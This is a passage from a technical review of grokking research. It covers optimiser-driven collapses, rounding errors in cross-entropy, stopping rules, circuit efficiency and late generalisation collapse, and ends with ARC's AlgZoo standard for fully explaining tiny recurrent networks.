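Janati and colleagues recorded one sudden failure in each of five Muon runs, between updates 16,056 and 18,069. Wang stopped his runs on subtraction and multiplication at 15,000 updates, so they could not have shown failures this late. Janati and colleagues also used a much higher hidden-layer learning rate, 0.03 compared with 0.001 in Wang's main experiment.

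To find which part of the network had failed, Janati and colleagues saved it immediately before and after a single damaging update. They then combined the features from one moment with the readout from the other, without any retraining. The table gives held-out accuracy in per cent:

| Seed | Before the update | New features, old readout | Old features, new readout | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
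| 0 | 95 | 96 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 | 94 | 94 | 14 | 9 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 90 | 91 | 51 | 54 |
| 4 | 91 | 99 | 67 | 66 |

The old readout worked at least as well on the new features as on the old ones, while the new readout failed on both. The immediate damage therefore came from AdamW's update to the readout.

A change in the readout, ΔW, changes the scores for an input with features h by

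ΔW·(h − μ) + ΔW·μ

where μ is the average of the features over the training inputs. The term ΔW·μ is the same for every input, so it raises or lowers the score of each answer regardless of the question. Janati and colleagues added this term alone to the old readout's scores, and the resulting accuracy was within 0.33 percentage points of the accuracy after the full update in all five runs. Adding only the other term left accuracy between 87 and 100%. The average had grown to a length of more than 10,000, so even a small change in the readout had a large effect.

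The failed networks' features still contained the answers. When Janati and colleagues applied their new-readout test to these features, the new readouts scored 98.2 to 100% on held-out pairs. Memorising networks fail this test.

AdamW made the damaging update, but the hidden layers also contributed to the failure. When Janati and colleagues froze either the hidden matrices or the parts that AdamW trained in an earlier run, the failure did not occur within 2,000 updates. As a practical remedy, they tried freezing the embeddings and the readout about 2,000 updates after grokking while Muon continued. In five one-layer runs, accuracy was at least 95% at every later check.

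### A rounding error in the loss

Part of the trouble starts in the calculation of cross-entropy. Computers usually do this in a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, so adding a number smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 leaves exactly 1. Let m be the margin by which the correct answer's score exceeds the combined scores of the others. (The combined score is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials.) The probability of the correct answer is then

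p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The slope of the loss with respect to the correct answer's score is p − 1. Once m exceeds about 16.6, the computer rounds p to 1, so this slope becomes zero. Each wrong answer's score keeps its small positive slope, because the format stores small numbers accurately as long as they aren't added to 1.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives an example with scores 9, −9 and −9, where the first answer is correct. The true slopes are about −3.0 × 10⁻⁸, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which add up to zero. Standard software returns zero for the first slope and the right values for the other two, so they no longer add up to zero. Such errors would hardly matter under plain SGD with an ordinary learning rate. But Adam and AdamW divide each step by the recent size of the slopes, so tiny slopes can still produce substantial steps.

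*The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022) described a cycle that begins long after a network has fitted its training data. The readout weights grow rapidly, the training loss spikes, and the weights then level off until the next cycle. The cycle occurred with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which all rescale their steps, but not with SGD. The cause was not yet known, but Thilak and colleagues suspected that the optimiser was reaching sharply curved parts of the loss.

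*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced the spikes to rounding. Calculating only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic, with the rest of the network still in 32-bit, eliminated them. According to the paper's theory, the missing slopes push the average of the readout weights in the opposite direction to the average features. This pushes the features further the other way, so both averages grow exponentially. Eventually m drops below the limit for some examples, and their missing slopes suddenly return. By then Adam has adapted to extremely small slopes, so it takes a step about 50 times as large as the previous one.

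Thilak and colleagues had also found that, without weight decay, grokking happened almost only when slingshots began. They used the same kind of task and optimiser as Power and colleagues did in their million-update run, so the late generalisation in that run may have depended partly on rounding errors.

Networks can generalise without the spikes. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP without weight decay on 40% of the addition table modulo 113. With ordinary cross-entropy, held-out accuracy stayed at chance. When they replaced the exponentials in the loss with StableMax, a function that grows more slowly, the network grokked even though its weights kept growing. They argue that once a network has fitted its data, the gradient mainly scales up all its scores. This lowers the loss without changing any answer, and eventually rounding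 stops further learning. Weight decay counteracts this growth, which helps explain why it so often seems necessary for grokking.

With weight decay, the spikes lowered held-out accuracy. Barron and colleagues rewrote the cross-entropy formula so that it never adds the small term to 1 before taking the logarithm. On addition modulo 31, their version reached 100% held-out accuracy in every run, while the standard formula averaged 94%. They also calculated that weight decay stops the growth of m near ln(1/ε), where ε is the small constant in AdamW's update. The usual ε of 10⁻⁸ gives 18.4, just above the 32-bit limit of 16.6. An ε of 10⁻⁷ gives 16.1, and standard cross-entropy then settles without spikes.

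### When correct arithmetic helped, and when it didn't

Janati and colleagues tested whether this rounding error caused the failures in their Muon runs. They restarted each of the five runs from update 6,000 with an accurate calculation of the loss. They counted a run as failed if its training and held-out accuracy were both below 90% at the same time. All five original runs had failed by update 30,000, but none of the corrected runs had failed by update 100,000. The lowest held-out accuracy recorded in the corrected runs was 98.9%.

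With Muon's learning rate reduced to a tenth from the same point, all five runs still failed. The reduction also cut the hidden layers' weight decay per update to a tenth, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of smaller Muon steps.

Another correction subtracts the average slope from each slope, so that they add up to zero again. Liu and colleagues had removed slingshots this way, and it prevented failures in all five of Janati and colleagues' runs between updates 15,000 and 20,000. Restoring the zero sum was enough to prevent failure over that period even though the corrected slopes were still wrong by 53 to 86% at the end. This correction is less reliable than calculating the loss accurately. In Barron and colleagues' tests with an ε of 10⁻¹² or 10⁻¹⁶, networks that used it ended with less than 50% held-out accuracy.

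Correcting the gradient only at the damaging update came too late, and all five networks still failed. By then, the average features were already very large. Moving 1% of the way along the update lowered the loss, but the full step overshot.

Rounding does not explain every collapse. Janati and colleagues also trained networks with RMS normalisation, which rescales the features to a standard size before each layer and before the readout. These runs used accurate cross-entropy from the start, but all four networks in the planned experiment still failed after grokking, between updates 14,271 and 15,789. An earlier pilot run had also failed.

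This time the embeddings caused the immediate damage. Restoring the old embeddings while keeping all the other changes brought held-out accuracy back to at least 98%. New readouts trained on the failed networks' features scored from 3% to 94%, so some of these networks had lost much of the information a readout could use. AdamW had trained the embeddings as well, but Janati and colleagues could not establish why its updates became so damaging.

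### What a fair comparison needs

The same learning rate can produce steps of different sizes in AdamW and Muon. Before the learning rate is applied, an orthogonalised 128 × 128 matrix has entries with a typical size of 0.09, while an AdamW step can have entries near 1. PyTorch also offers two rules for Muon's scale factor. For a square matrix of this size, the rule designed to match the typical size of AdamW's steps makes Muon's steps more than twice as long as the original rule does. Each optimiser, and each version of Muon, therefore needs its own search for a learning rate and weight decay.

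A fair comparison has to test a wide enough range of learning rates for both optimisers. *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026) reports that a new variant of Muon grokked addition modulo 107 in 220 updates, 20.5 times as fast as ordinary Muon. The comparison used one seed for each modulus and two learning rates for each optimiser. Ordinary Muon worked better at the lower of its two rates, so an even lower one might have narrowed the gap.

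In Janati and colleagues' results, Muon's measured speedup over AdamW depends heavily on which settings are compared. They chose the fastest AdamW setting that had stayed stable in the initial search. No Muon setting had stayed stable, so they chose the fastest one. Over five seeds, the median time to grok was 8,300 updates for AdamW and 5,400 for Muon, a ratio of 1.54. Comparing the fastest setting of each in the initial search gives a ratio of 1.17, but that AdamW setting often failed to grok with other seeds. Averaging over every setting that grokked gives a ratio of 2.34, but this leaves out the four AdamW settings that never grokked.

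At the chosen settings, AdamW took between 4,000 and 11,700 updates, while Muon always took 5,300 or 5,400. Comparing them on a single seed could have reversed the result, because AdamW's fastest run needed fewer updates than any of Muon's. Counting updates also favours Muon, because each Muon update takes longer. In Janati and colleagues' two-layer runs, AdamW needed 2.2 times as many updates as Muon, but Muon saved only about a fifth of the time.

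Finally, a claim that an optimiser is stable should state how many updates it covers and how often the run was checked. After the correction, Janati and colleagues' runs went 94,000 updates without failing. The researchers checked training accuracy at every update, but held-out accuracy only every 100 updates unless training accuracy had fallen below 90%. They could therefore have missed a brief drop in held-out accuracy if training accuracy stayed high.

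## When training stops: too early, late and very late

The length of a training run affects whether an optimiser looks stable and most of what a researcher finds in the trained network. In a grokking run, for example, the network can have memorised answers early on, a general algorithm later, and only part of that algorithm much later.

### Before held-out accuracy rises

Early stopping usually has a patience setting, the number of updates that training may continue without an improvement. In Power and colleagues' million-update division run, held-out loss worsened for so long that only a patience of about 100,000 updates or more would have kept training going. Any ordinary setting would have produced a network with held-out accuracy close to chance.

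Such a network may already contain parts of the general algorithm. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with 256 hidden ReLU neurons on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. Some networks were trained only on correct answers, and others on data in which 5 to 30% of the answers were wrong. Swaroop saved the weights when training accuracy first reached 99%, and again at the end of the run. Each run ended when held-out accuracy had gone 50,000 updates without improving by at least 0.01 percentage points, or at update 500,000.

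Most neurons in the networks trained on correct answers had a single main frequency. Their input weights formed nearly square waves, which switch between a high and a low value, whereas He and colleagues found smooth cosines in a similar network. The phase of each neuron's output wave was almost exactly the sum of the phases of its two input waves. This generalizes the finding by He and colleagues that the output phase was twice the input phase when both numbers shared one phase.

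Swaroop then read a frequency k and three phases from each neuron and built a new network from ideal waves:

input weight for a = sign(cos(2πka/97 − φ₁))

input weight for b = sign(cos(2πkb/97 − φ₂))

output weight for c = cos(2πkc/97 − φ₃)

Every wave had the same strength, and all biases were zero. The table gives held-out accuracy in per cent, averaged over 15 seeds:

| Wrong training answers | Network at 99% training accuracy | Rebuilt from it | Network at the end | Rebuilt from it |
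|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | 85.2 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 10% | 0.0 | 84.0 | 55.2 | 99.5 |
| 20% | 0.0 | 78.0 | 5.2 | 98.5 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 67.6 | 0.4 | 95.8 |

The most striking result, a rise from 0.40% to 95.8%, comes from networks at the end of training on data with 30% wrong answers. Those networks never generalised in the time allowed, so the relevant result for networks on their way to grokking is the rise from 0 to 85.2% with correct training answers.

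Part of this accuracy comes from the rebuilding. Swaroop supplied the shape of the waves, their equal strength and the zero biases. The procedure also removed everything that a single wave per weight vector cannot express, including memorised answers. When Swaroop kept the strengths and biases that the networks had learned, those rebuilt from early checkpoints scored only 37 to 63%. An untrained network with the same number of neurons, built from random input phases with each output phase set to their sum, scored 98.5%. So given the template and a good spread of frequencies, a rebuilt network needs little from training beyond the right relation between the phases.

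That relation came from training, because the same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1%, which is chance level. We would also expect it from He and colleagues' equations, in which a neuron's phases start turning towards a match while the network still gives all answers nearly equal probabilities. So the memorising networks had an important part of the algorithm but could not yet use it to answer held-out pairs. It remains untested whether training on entirely random answers would produce the same relation, since at least 70% of the training answers were correct in every run.

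A network may have learned the algorithm even if its rebuilt version scores poorly. Networks that used tanh, an S-shaped function, in place of ReLU scored 99.6%, but their rebuilt versions scored about 1%. Many of their neurons had an output phase half a turn away from the sum, and the template gave these neurons the wrong sign.

### While the training loss is flat

A researcher who watches only the training loss may stop a run too early because the loss has levelled off. In the 20 runs by Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, networks reached 91.7 to 98.4% held-out accuracy while the loss was flat at about 1.5. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of 22% for the correct answer, which is enough for perfect training accuracy as long as none of the other 30 answers gets a higher probability.

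At regular checkpoints, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a new readout, much as Janati and colleagues did. The new readout first reached 90% held-out accuracy at update 6,500 in every run, while the network's own readout reached it between updates 9,631 and 11,665. The hidden layer could therefore support correct answers to most held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network gave them. Over the flat period, the share of the hidden neurons' variation that depended only on a + b rose from 2% to 12%.

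The flat loss depended on the Muon-like updates. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan instead used an ordinary gradient direction for the hidden layers of deeper networks, keeping the step length fixed, the networks still generalised, but the loss kept falling as they did.

The modulus mattered too. In separate runs with one hidden layer, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used a test that required, among other conditions, at least three quarters of the rise in held-out accuracy to happen while the loss was within about 3% of its peak. Nine of ten runs passed modulo 23 and four of ten modulo 31, but none passed modulo 47, 61 or 101. The researchers fixed the settings and the period of interest before the 20 main runs, so they could not have picked a flat stretch afterwards. But they chose both using held-out accuracy from earlier trials, so the runs show that learning can happen while the loss is flat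 and give little evidence of how often it does.

In one-layer transformers trained in a similar way, training loss rose while held-out accuracy approached 100%, so stopping when the loss began to rise would have been too early. Continuing was also risky for two-layer transformers. They began to make mistakes on training pairs 1,400 to 5,700 updates after first reaching 99% held-out accuracy, and six of ten ended below 99%.

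The order of events was also different in the transformers. In all 30 runs, the new readout passed 50% held-out accuracy later than the network's own readout, typically by 500 to 1,200 updates. A new readout is therefore not a dependable early signal for every architecture.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) track the readout separately from the representation, which is the set of values the readout receives. They measure the representation by projecting it onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear readout can still separate inputs with different answers at least half of the time. A good representation stays separable in fewer dimensions, so its critical dimension is lower.

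They applied this to modular addition, reorderings of five objects and sparse parity. The critical dimension started falling well before held-out accuracy rose. Depending on the task and architecture, 20 to 80% of the total fall came before the rise for training inputs, and 5 to 50% for held-out inputs. This contradicts a strict version of an earlier theory, in which the representation stays nearly fixed until grokking begins. Still, at least half of the fall for held-out inputs came during or after the rise.

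Chou and colleagues also measured how well the representation grouped inputs with the same answer. Until the networks generalised, it grouped training inputs much better than held-out ones, and the gap was usually largest just after a network had fitted its training set. The gap was much smaller in comparable networks that did not grok. Chou and colleagues conclude that the readout learns in a direction that favours the training data. But with a linear readout, this measure depends only on the representation. It shows which way training pushes the readout, so it is only indirect evidence about what the readout has learned.

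If the representation changes before accuracy does, a measurement of it might tell researchers whether to keep waiting. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, use the spectral entropy

H = −(p₁·ln p₁ + p₂·ln p₂ + … + p_d·ln p_d) / ln d

where d is the number of dimensions of the representation and each p is the share of its variation that lies along one direction. H is 1 if the variation is spread evenly and 0 if it all lies along a single direction. In ten runs of a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, H always fell below about 0.61 before held-out accuracy reached 99%, by 1,020 updates on average. With 128 dimensions, a value of 0.61 would mean that the variation is spread over the equivalent of about 19 equal directions.

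When Truong and colleagues mixed representations during training to keep H from falling, grokking happened about 5,000 updates later. The delay grew to 8,300 updates when they also kept the size of the weights on its usual course. This suggests that the fall in H plays a part in generalisation. But H also fell in MLPs that never generalised, so a low H is not enough reason to expect generalisation. The threshold was also different for reorderings, so a researcher would need completed runs on the same task to know which value to watch for.

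### Why the network switches

Training can still change a network that already answers all its training examples correctly. Larger weights can lower the cross-entropy by raising the network's scores, while weight decay shrinks the weights. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that this balance favours "efficient" circuits, which produce large scores from small weights.

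In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the scores by c^κ. With three layers, doubling the scores takes weights 1.26 times as large, which raises the sum of their squares by 59%. An efficient circuit starts with a smaller sum, so the same gain in confidence adds less to the weight penalty. Training can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the less efficient one.

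Varma and colleagues propose that grokking requires three things. The network must be able to fit the training data with either a memorising or a general circuit, the general circuit must be more efficient, and it must also be slower to learn. They tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables:

score = w₁·(general table) + w₂·(memorising table)

Both tables were right on the training data, and the memorising table was confidently wrong on everything else. Training changed only the strength of each table. Each strength was the product of two trainable numbers, so a small starting value made it grow slowly, as in Barak and colleagues' product network. The simulation showed the usual delayed drop in held-out loss. When the general table was less efficient, held-out loss never fell, and when both were equally quick to learn, there was no delay. The three conditions are therefore enough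 to produce grokking in a simple model, but real circuits are not fixed tables with a single adjustable strength.

### How much data the general circuit needs to win

Efficiency also depends on the number of training examples. Extra examples make memorising less efficient but don't affect the efficiency of the general circuit, much as Nanda and colleagues had argued. Memorising should therefore be more efficient than the general circuit when the training set is very small, and less efficient when it is large. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two are equally efficient the critical dataset size.

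To measure memorisation and the general circuit separately, researchers trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. Some were given random answers, which a network can only memorise. Others were given so many correct examples that the waves used in the rotation method accounted for over 95% of the size of their scores. As predicted, memorising took larger weights as the number of examples grew, while the general circuit needed weights of about the same size for any number of examples. Results varied considerably between networks with different seeds, perhaps because some sets of key frequencies are more efficient than others.

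The theory led Varma and colleagues to predict that a network could lose a rule it had already learned, which they call ungrokking. They trained transformers on the whole addition table until the models answered everything correctly, then continued training them on only part of it. If the remaining part was large enough, the network kept its accuracy on the removed pairs. Below a certain size, its accuracy on them fell to near zero. The transition was sharp, and the size at which it occurred hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, again as predicted. They found the same pattern on several other tasks.

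Near the critical size, a run can stay at an intermediate accuracy. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or 12 to 16% of the table. At least six ended with partial accuracy, such as 83%, long after fitting their training pairs. Many others stayed at an intermediate accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalised fully. The researchers suspect that more runs would have generalised fully with further training.

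Given these results, a network reported to have had too little data may instead have been trained too briefly. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise within 40,000 updates when trained on 20% of the same table. That is 2,554 pairs, well above the critical size, so on this account the runs may have ended too soon. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues put the minimum at about 25% of the table for networks whose total weight size they held constant. That constraint, the length of the runs, or both may have raised the figure.

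The theory's biggest gap is that it relies on weight decay, although networks sometimes grok without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker bias, but they did not test this. The theory also does not explain why the general circuit is slower to learn, or why the delay grows so quickly as the training set shrinks.

### Starting weights and weight decay

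Liu and colleagues attribute the length of the delay to the size of the weights. They trained networks with the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) fixed at many values. Training loss plotted against the norm was L-shaped, because any sufficiently large norm allowed the network to fit its data. Held-out loss was U-shaped, with its lowest point at an intermediate norm.

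A network that starts with a norm w₀ above this middle value w* soon finds weights nearby that fit the training data. After that the gradient is close to zero, and weight decay shrinks the weights at a rate γ until they reach the middle value, which takes a time of

t = ln(w₀/w*) / γ

Weaker weight decay delays generalisation but doesn't change how long the network takes to fit the training data, so the wait between fitting and generalising is longer.

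On modular addition, the measured delay was inversely proportional to weight decay over about two orders of magnitude. Liu and colleagues nearly removed the delay by starting a transformer with slightly smaller weights than usual and holding the weight norm constant, so that training and held-out accuracy rose together. In an ordinary run, the norm peaked while the network was memorising and ended below its starting value.

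This account fits well with Varma and colleagues' account. The network switches to the general circuit only if there is weight decay, and the strength of the decay determines how long the switch takes. But a falling weight norm can't be the whole explanation, because Prieto and colleagues' network grokked while its weights kept growing.

Liu and colleagues produced a delay on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by using only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and multiplying the starting weights by a constant. The network quickly fitted these images, but its accuracy on new ones improved much later.

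Chou and colleagues call this example spurious grokking. When they repeated the experiment, the critical dimension rose during the delay and a newly trained readout became less accurate, so the representation got worse. In the arithmetic and parity tasks, the representation had improved during the same stage. Both the delay and the deterioration disappeared when they used standard starting weights and the full training set.

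### Ten million updates

Researchers normally end a run soon after held-out accuracy reaches its maximum. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, continued the MNIST experiment for ten million updates without weight decay, using 1,000 images and starting weights eight times the usual size. Accuracy on new images began to rise quickly after about 100,000 updates and peaked at around one million. It then fell to about 50% while the network still classified every training image correctly, a pattern Prakash and Martin call anti-grokking.

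Unlike ungrokking, it happens without any change to the training data. Rounding errors in cross-entropy caused some of the failures that Janati and colleagues found in networks trained with Muon, but those errors can't be the cause here because Prakash and Martin used squared error and 64-bit arithmetic.

A small weight decay of 0.01 largely prevented the collapse, and accuracy stayed close to its peak after a slight dip. With starting weights four times the usual size instead of eight, average accuracy still fell from 89% in the grokking phase to 62% in the late phase, so the collapse doesn't require one exact scale. However, it comes from the set-up that Chou and colleagues consider spurious, and may not occur in a network trained on MNIST in the ordinary way.

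Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, also trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Its average held-out accuracy fell from 97% to 68% late in training. They describe the accuracy in both experiments as collapsing "back to chance", but chance is 10% for the digits and less than 1% for the sums. They compared training with and without weight decay only for the digits.

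The three strongest frequencies in the transformer's embeddings stayed the same throughout training. Their share of the power was about 28% before grokking, 89% at the peak and 12% after the decline. Someone who analysed only the last checkpoint would find the right frequencies but could easily miss how much the network had once relied on them.

Prakash and Martin's main warning sign needs no held-out data. They shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement, and compare the shuffled matrix's eigenvalues with the range expected from random numbers. An eigenvalue far outside this range, which they call a correlation trap, can arise from a few extremely large weights. They found no traps in either network before the decline. By the end of training without weight decay, the first layer of the digit network had an average of 7.5 traps.

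With weight decay, the same layer still had two traps, although accuracy had barely dropped. A trap is therefore a reason to check held-out accuracy, but it can't show on its own that the network has stopped generalising. Prakash and Martin also didn't test whether removing the extreme weights during training prevents the decline, so the weights may be a symptom of the decline rather than its cause.

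### What to report about stopping

A study should state its stopping rule in enough detail for someone else to apply it. Swaroop does this by specifying the quantity monitored, the smallest improvement that counts, how long to wait without one before stopping, and the maximum number of updates. The study should also report the final training loss, even for a network with perfect accuracy, because Méloux and colleagues found fewer perfect circuits in logic-gate networks whose training stopped at a high loss.

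When a network fails to learn the rule, the report should state the length of the run, as in "did not generalise within 40,000 updates". Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the network had too little data or too little training time. If the size of the training set changed during the run, the report should give both sizes, since the smaller one may be below the critical size.

Checkpoints are most useful when each comes a fixed percentage later than the one before. In the ten-million-update MNIST run, saving every 100,000 updates would produce 100 checkpoints, but the first would come after the network had fitted its training images. Saving ten checkpoints for every tenfold increase in updates, starting at update 100, would produce only 51 and cover the whole course of training. Whatever the spacing, researchers should keep the weights from when the network first fits the training data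 perfectly, when its held-out accuracy is highest, and when the run ends.

Researchers should also say which checkpoint they analysed and how they chose it. If they picked the one with the highest held-out accuracy, that accuracy is likely to be slightly too high. Testing on a third set of inputs, used neither to train the network nor to choose the checkpoint, gives a fairer estimate. Researchers should report any accuracy obtained with a new readout or rebuilt weights next to the unmodified network's accuracy at the same checkpoint.

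## AlgZoo: how fully a tiny network can be explained

After choosing a checkpoint, a researcher still has to decide when an explanation of it is complete. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, five waves left 5% of the variance in the scores unexplained, but this figure alone doesn't show whether the missing part matters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, proposes a stricter standard. An explanation should let one calculate a network's accuracy from its weights, with no more computation than it takes to estimate that accuracy by running the network on random inputs.

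Hilton presented this standard in January 2026 in ARC's *AlgZoo*, along with a collection of trained networks for testing it. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each learned one of four kinds of algorithmic task. The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network but could not fully explain it.

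Other collections set a looser goal than ARC, which wants an explanation to produce a checkable number. Entrants to Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, for example, receive a small trained network each month and try to work out its algorithm.

### Two ways to score an explanation

ARC calls the calculation a mechanistic estimate. Such an estimate is deduced from the network's structure, whereas sampling generalises from individual examples. It can be crude. If a network chooses among ten positions, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that needs no analysis of the weights.

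One way to score an estimate is to compare its mean squared error with the computation it needs. If the true accuracy is p, testing the network on N random inputs gives an estimate with

mean squared error = p(1 − p) / N

If a network's accuracy is 95.3%, estimating it from 10,000 sampled inputs gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many inputs. A mechanistic estimate matches sampling if its error is no larger for the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do this if it is given suitable advice about the network.

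An estimate for a single network can be close by luck, so ARC adds enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and averages the squared error over many noisy copies. Averaging over networks trained from different seeds would be better but takes more compute.

The other method, surprise accounting, measures how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. An event with probability q carries −log₂ q bits of surprise, so a correct guess about a coin flip carries 1 bit. The total includes the surprise of every check within the explanation, plus any that remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights, which can't exceed the number of bits needed to store them.

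### Ten parameters, six regions

ARC has spent most of its time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read one number at a time and update their hidden neurons after each:

new h = ReLU(W·h + u·x)

Here x is the latest number, h holds the values of the hidden neurons, and u and W are weights. A readout turns the final h into one score per position. The network has no biases. The test inputs come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

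The smallest network has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. Rescaling the neurons makes their input weights +1 and −1 without changing the network's answers. After the network reads x₀, one neuron therefore holds x₀ if x₀ is positive, and the other holds −x₀ if x₀ is negative.

Suppose x₀ is positive. After the second number, the two neurons are

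first = ReLU(x₁ − a·x₀)

second = ReLU(c·x₀ − x₁)

where a is at most 1 and c is at least 1. The score for position 1 minus the score for position 0 is Q·second − P·first, with P and Q positive. A positive difference means that the network picks x₁ as the smaller number.

| Value of x₁ | Active neurons | Difference between the scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below a·x₀ | Second | Q·(c·x₀ − x₁) | Always right |
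| Between a·x₀ and c·x₀ | Both | (aP + cQ)·x₀ − (P + Q)·x₁ | Right except near a tie |
| Above c·x₀ | First | −P·(x₁ − a·x₀) | Always right |

A negative x₀ gives three similar regions, so there are six in all. Errors can occur only in the two regions where both neurons are active. The network would make no errors there if the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ were equal. In the trained network, they differ by about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

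The error rate follows from a little geometry. On a plot of x₁ against x₀, the network switches its answer along a line with a slope of about 1 + 1/2,048 instead of 1. The angle between these two lines is about 1/4,096 of a radian. There is one such wedge on each side of the origin, and Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the share of wrong answers is

(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π = 1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

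This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to be as precise.

The analysis also shows that a network gets every pair right if a, c and their counterparts for negative x₀ are all 1 and the readout weights are equal. The neurons are then ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

### Counting to forty bits

ARC counts the surprise in this explanation as follows:

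| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions with one active neuron | 4 |
| Whether the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in both of the other regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains after that, because the calculation is essentially exact. The four comparisons in the third row look redundant. In each of those regions, the ratio of the two coefficients is the size of one weight in W, and the second row has already compared that size with 1. Without these four comparisons, the total would be about 36 bits.

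ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that training supplied, because training probably had to make the coefficients in the two shared regions almost equal. ARC did not measure that amount separately, so the conclusion that the network is fully understood depends partly on judgement.

Checking regions one by one works only for very small networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. The checks would soon contain more bits than the weights and take more computation than sampling.

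### Thirty-two parameters and approximate symmetry

The next network has four hidden neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Its neurons can be on or off in up to 512 combinations over the three steps, though many never occur. ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights.

In the perfect two-neuron network, reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the values of the two neurons, and therefore the two scores. This symmetry makes the three regions with negative x₀ mirror images of the other three, so one only has to check half of them. In a trained network, the matching weights are only roughly equal. Treating them as equal reduces the computation and the bits of surprise, but makes the estimate less accurate.

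ARC produced two estimates for the 32-parameter network, which rely on different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. Both roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, but ARC is less certain that they amount to a full understanding. The analysis also led to a hand-built network with 99.99% accuracy.

### The running maximum in the 432-parameter network

The third network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and reaches 95.3% accuracy. The ceiling on its on–off patterns is about 4 × 10⁴³, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable role instead. After rescaling, five neurons approximately follow these rules, where N2 is neuron 2 and the values on the right come from the previous step:

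new N2 = ReLU(N2 + N4)

new N4 = ReLU(x − N2 − N4)

new N7 = ReLU(N2 + N4 − x)

new N6 = ReLU(N2 − x)

new N1 = ReLU(N2 + N4 + N6 − N7 − x)

These are the values for the sequence 0.5, 1.4, 0.9, 1.1 if the rules hold exactly:

| Number just read | N2 | N4 | N7 | N6 | N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

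N2 and N4 always add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if every number has been negative. N2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and N4 holds any increase since then. N7 is the current maximum minus the latest number.

N6 is the same as N7 except that it leaves out the second-latest number, and N1 leaves out the third-latest. In the last row, N6 leaves out 0.9 and still equals N7, so 0.9 was not the maximum. N1 leaves out 1.4 and falls to zero, so 1.4 was the maximum and the latest number, 1.1, is the largest of the others.

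ARC calls these leave-one-out maxima. It extended the idea to a hand-built network that uses 22 hidden neurons to compute all ten and is right 99% of the time.

The hand-built network doesn't explain the trained one, which has only 16 hidden neurons. ARC found that most of the trained neurons have no counterpart in the hand-built network, and most of the 11 neurons outside the group of five have dense connections that are harder to interpret. The five rules are also approximations, and their errors matter more in neurons that build on several others. ARC therefore can't calculate from this account that the accuracy is 95.3% rather than, say, 90%. It has set an open challenge to produce an estimate that matches sampling on this network, which it would consider a major research breakthrough.

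### Attempts at the challenge

Readers of ARC's post on the forum LessWrong took up the challenge. One of them described neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explained 99% of the variation in the input these neurons receive from the previous step.

Keane found that the network makes no mistakes when all inputs except the two largest are set to zero. Its errors on ordinary sequences must therefore come from interference by the other eight numbers. Switching off almost any neuron greatly lowered accuracy, so the network apparently has few redundant neurons.

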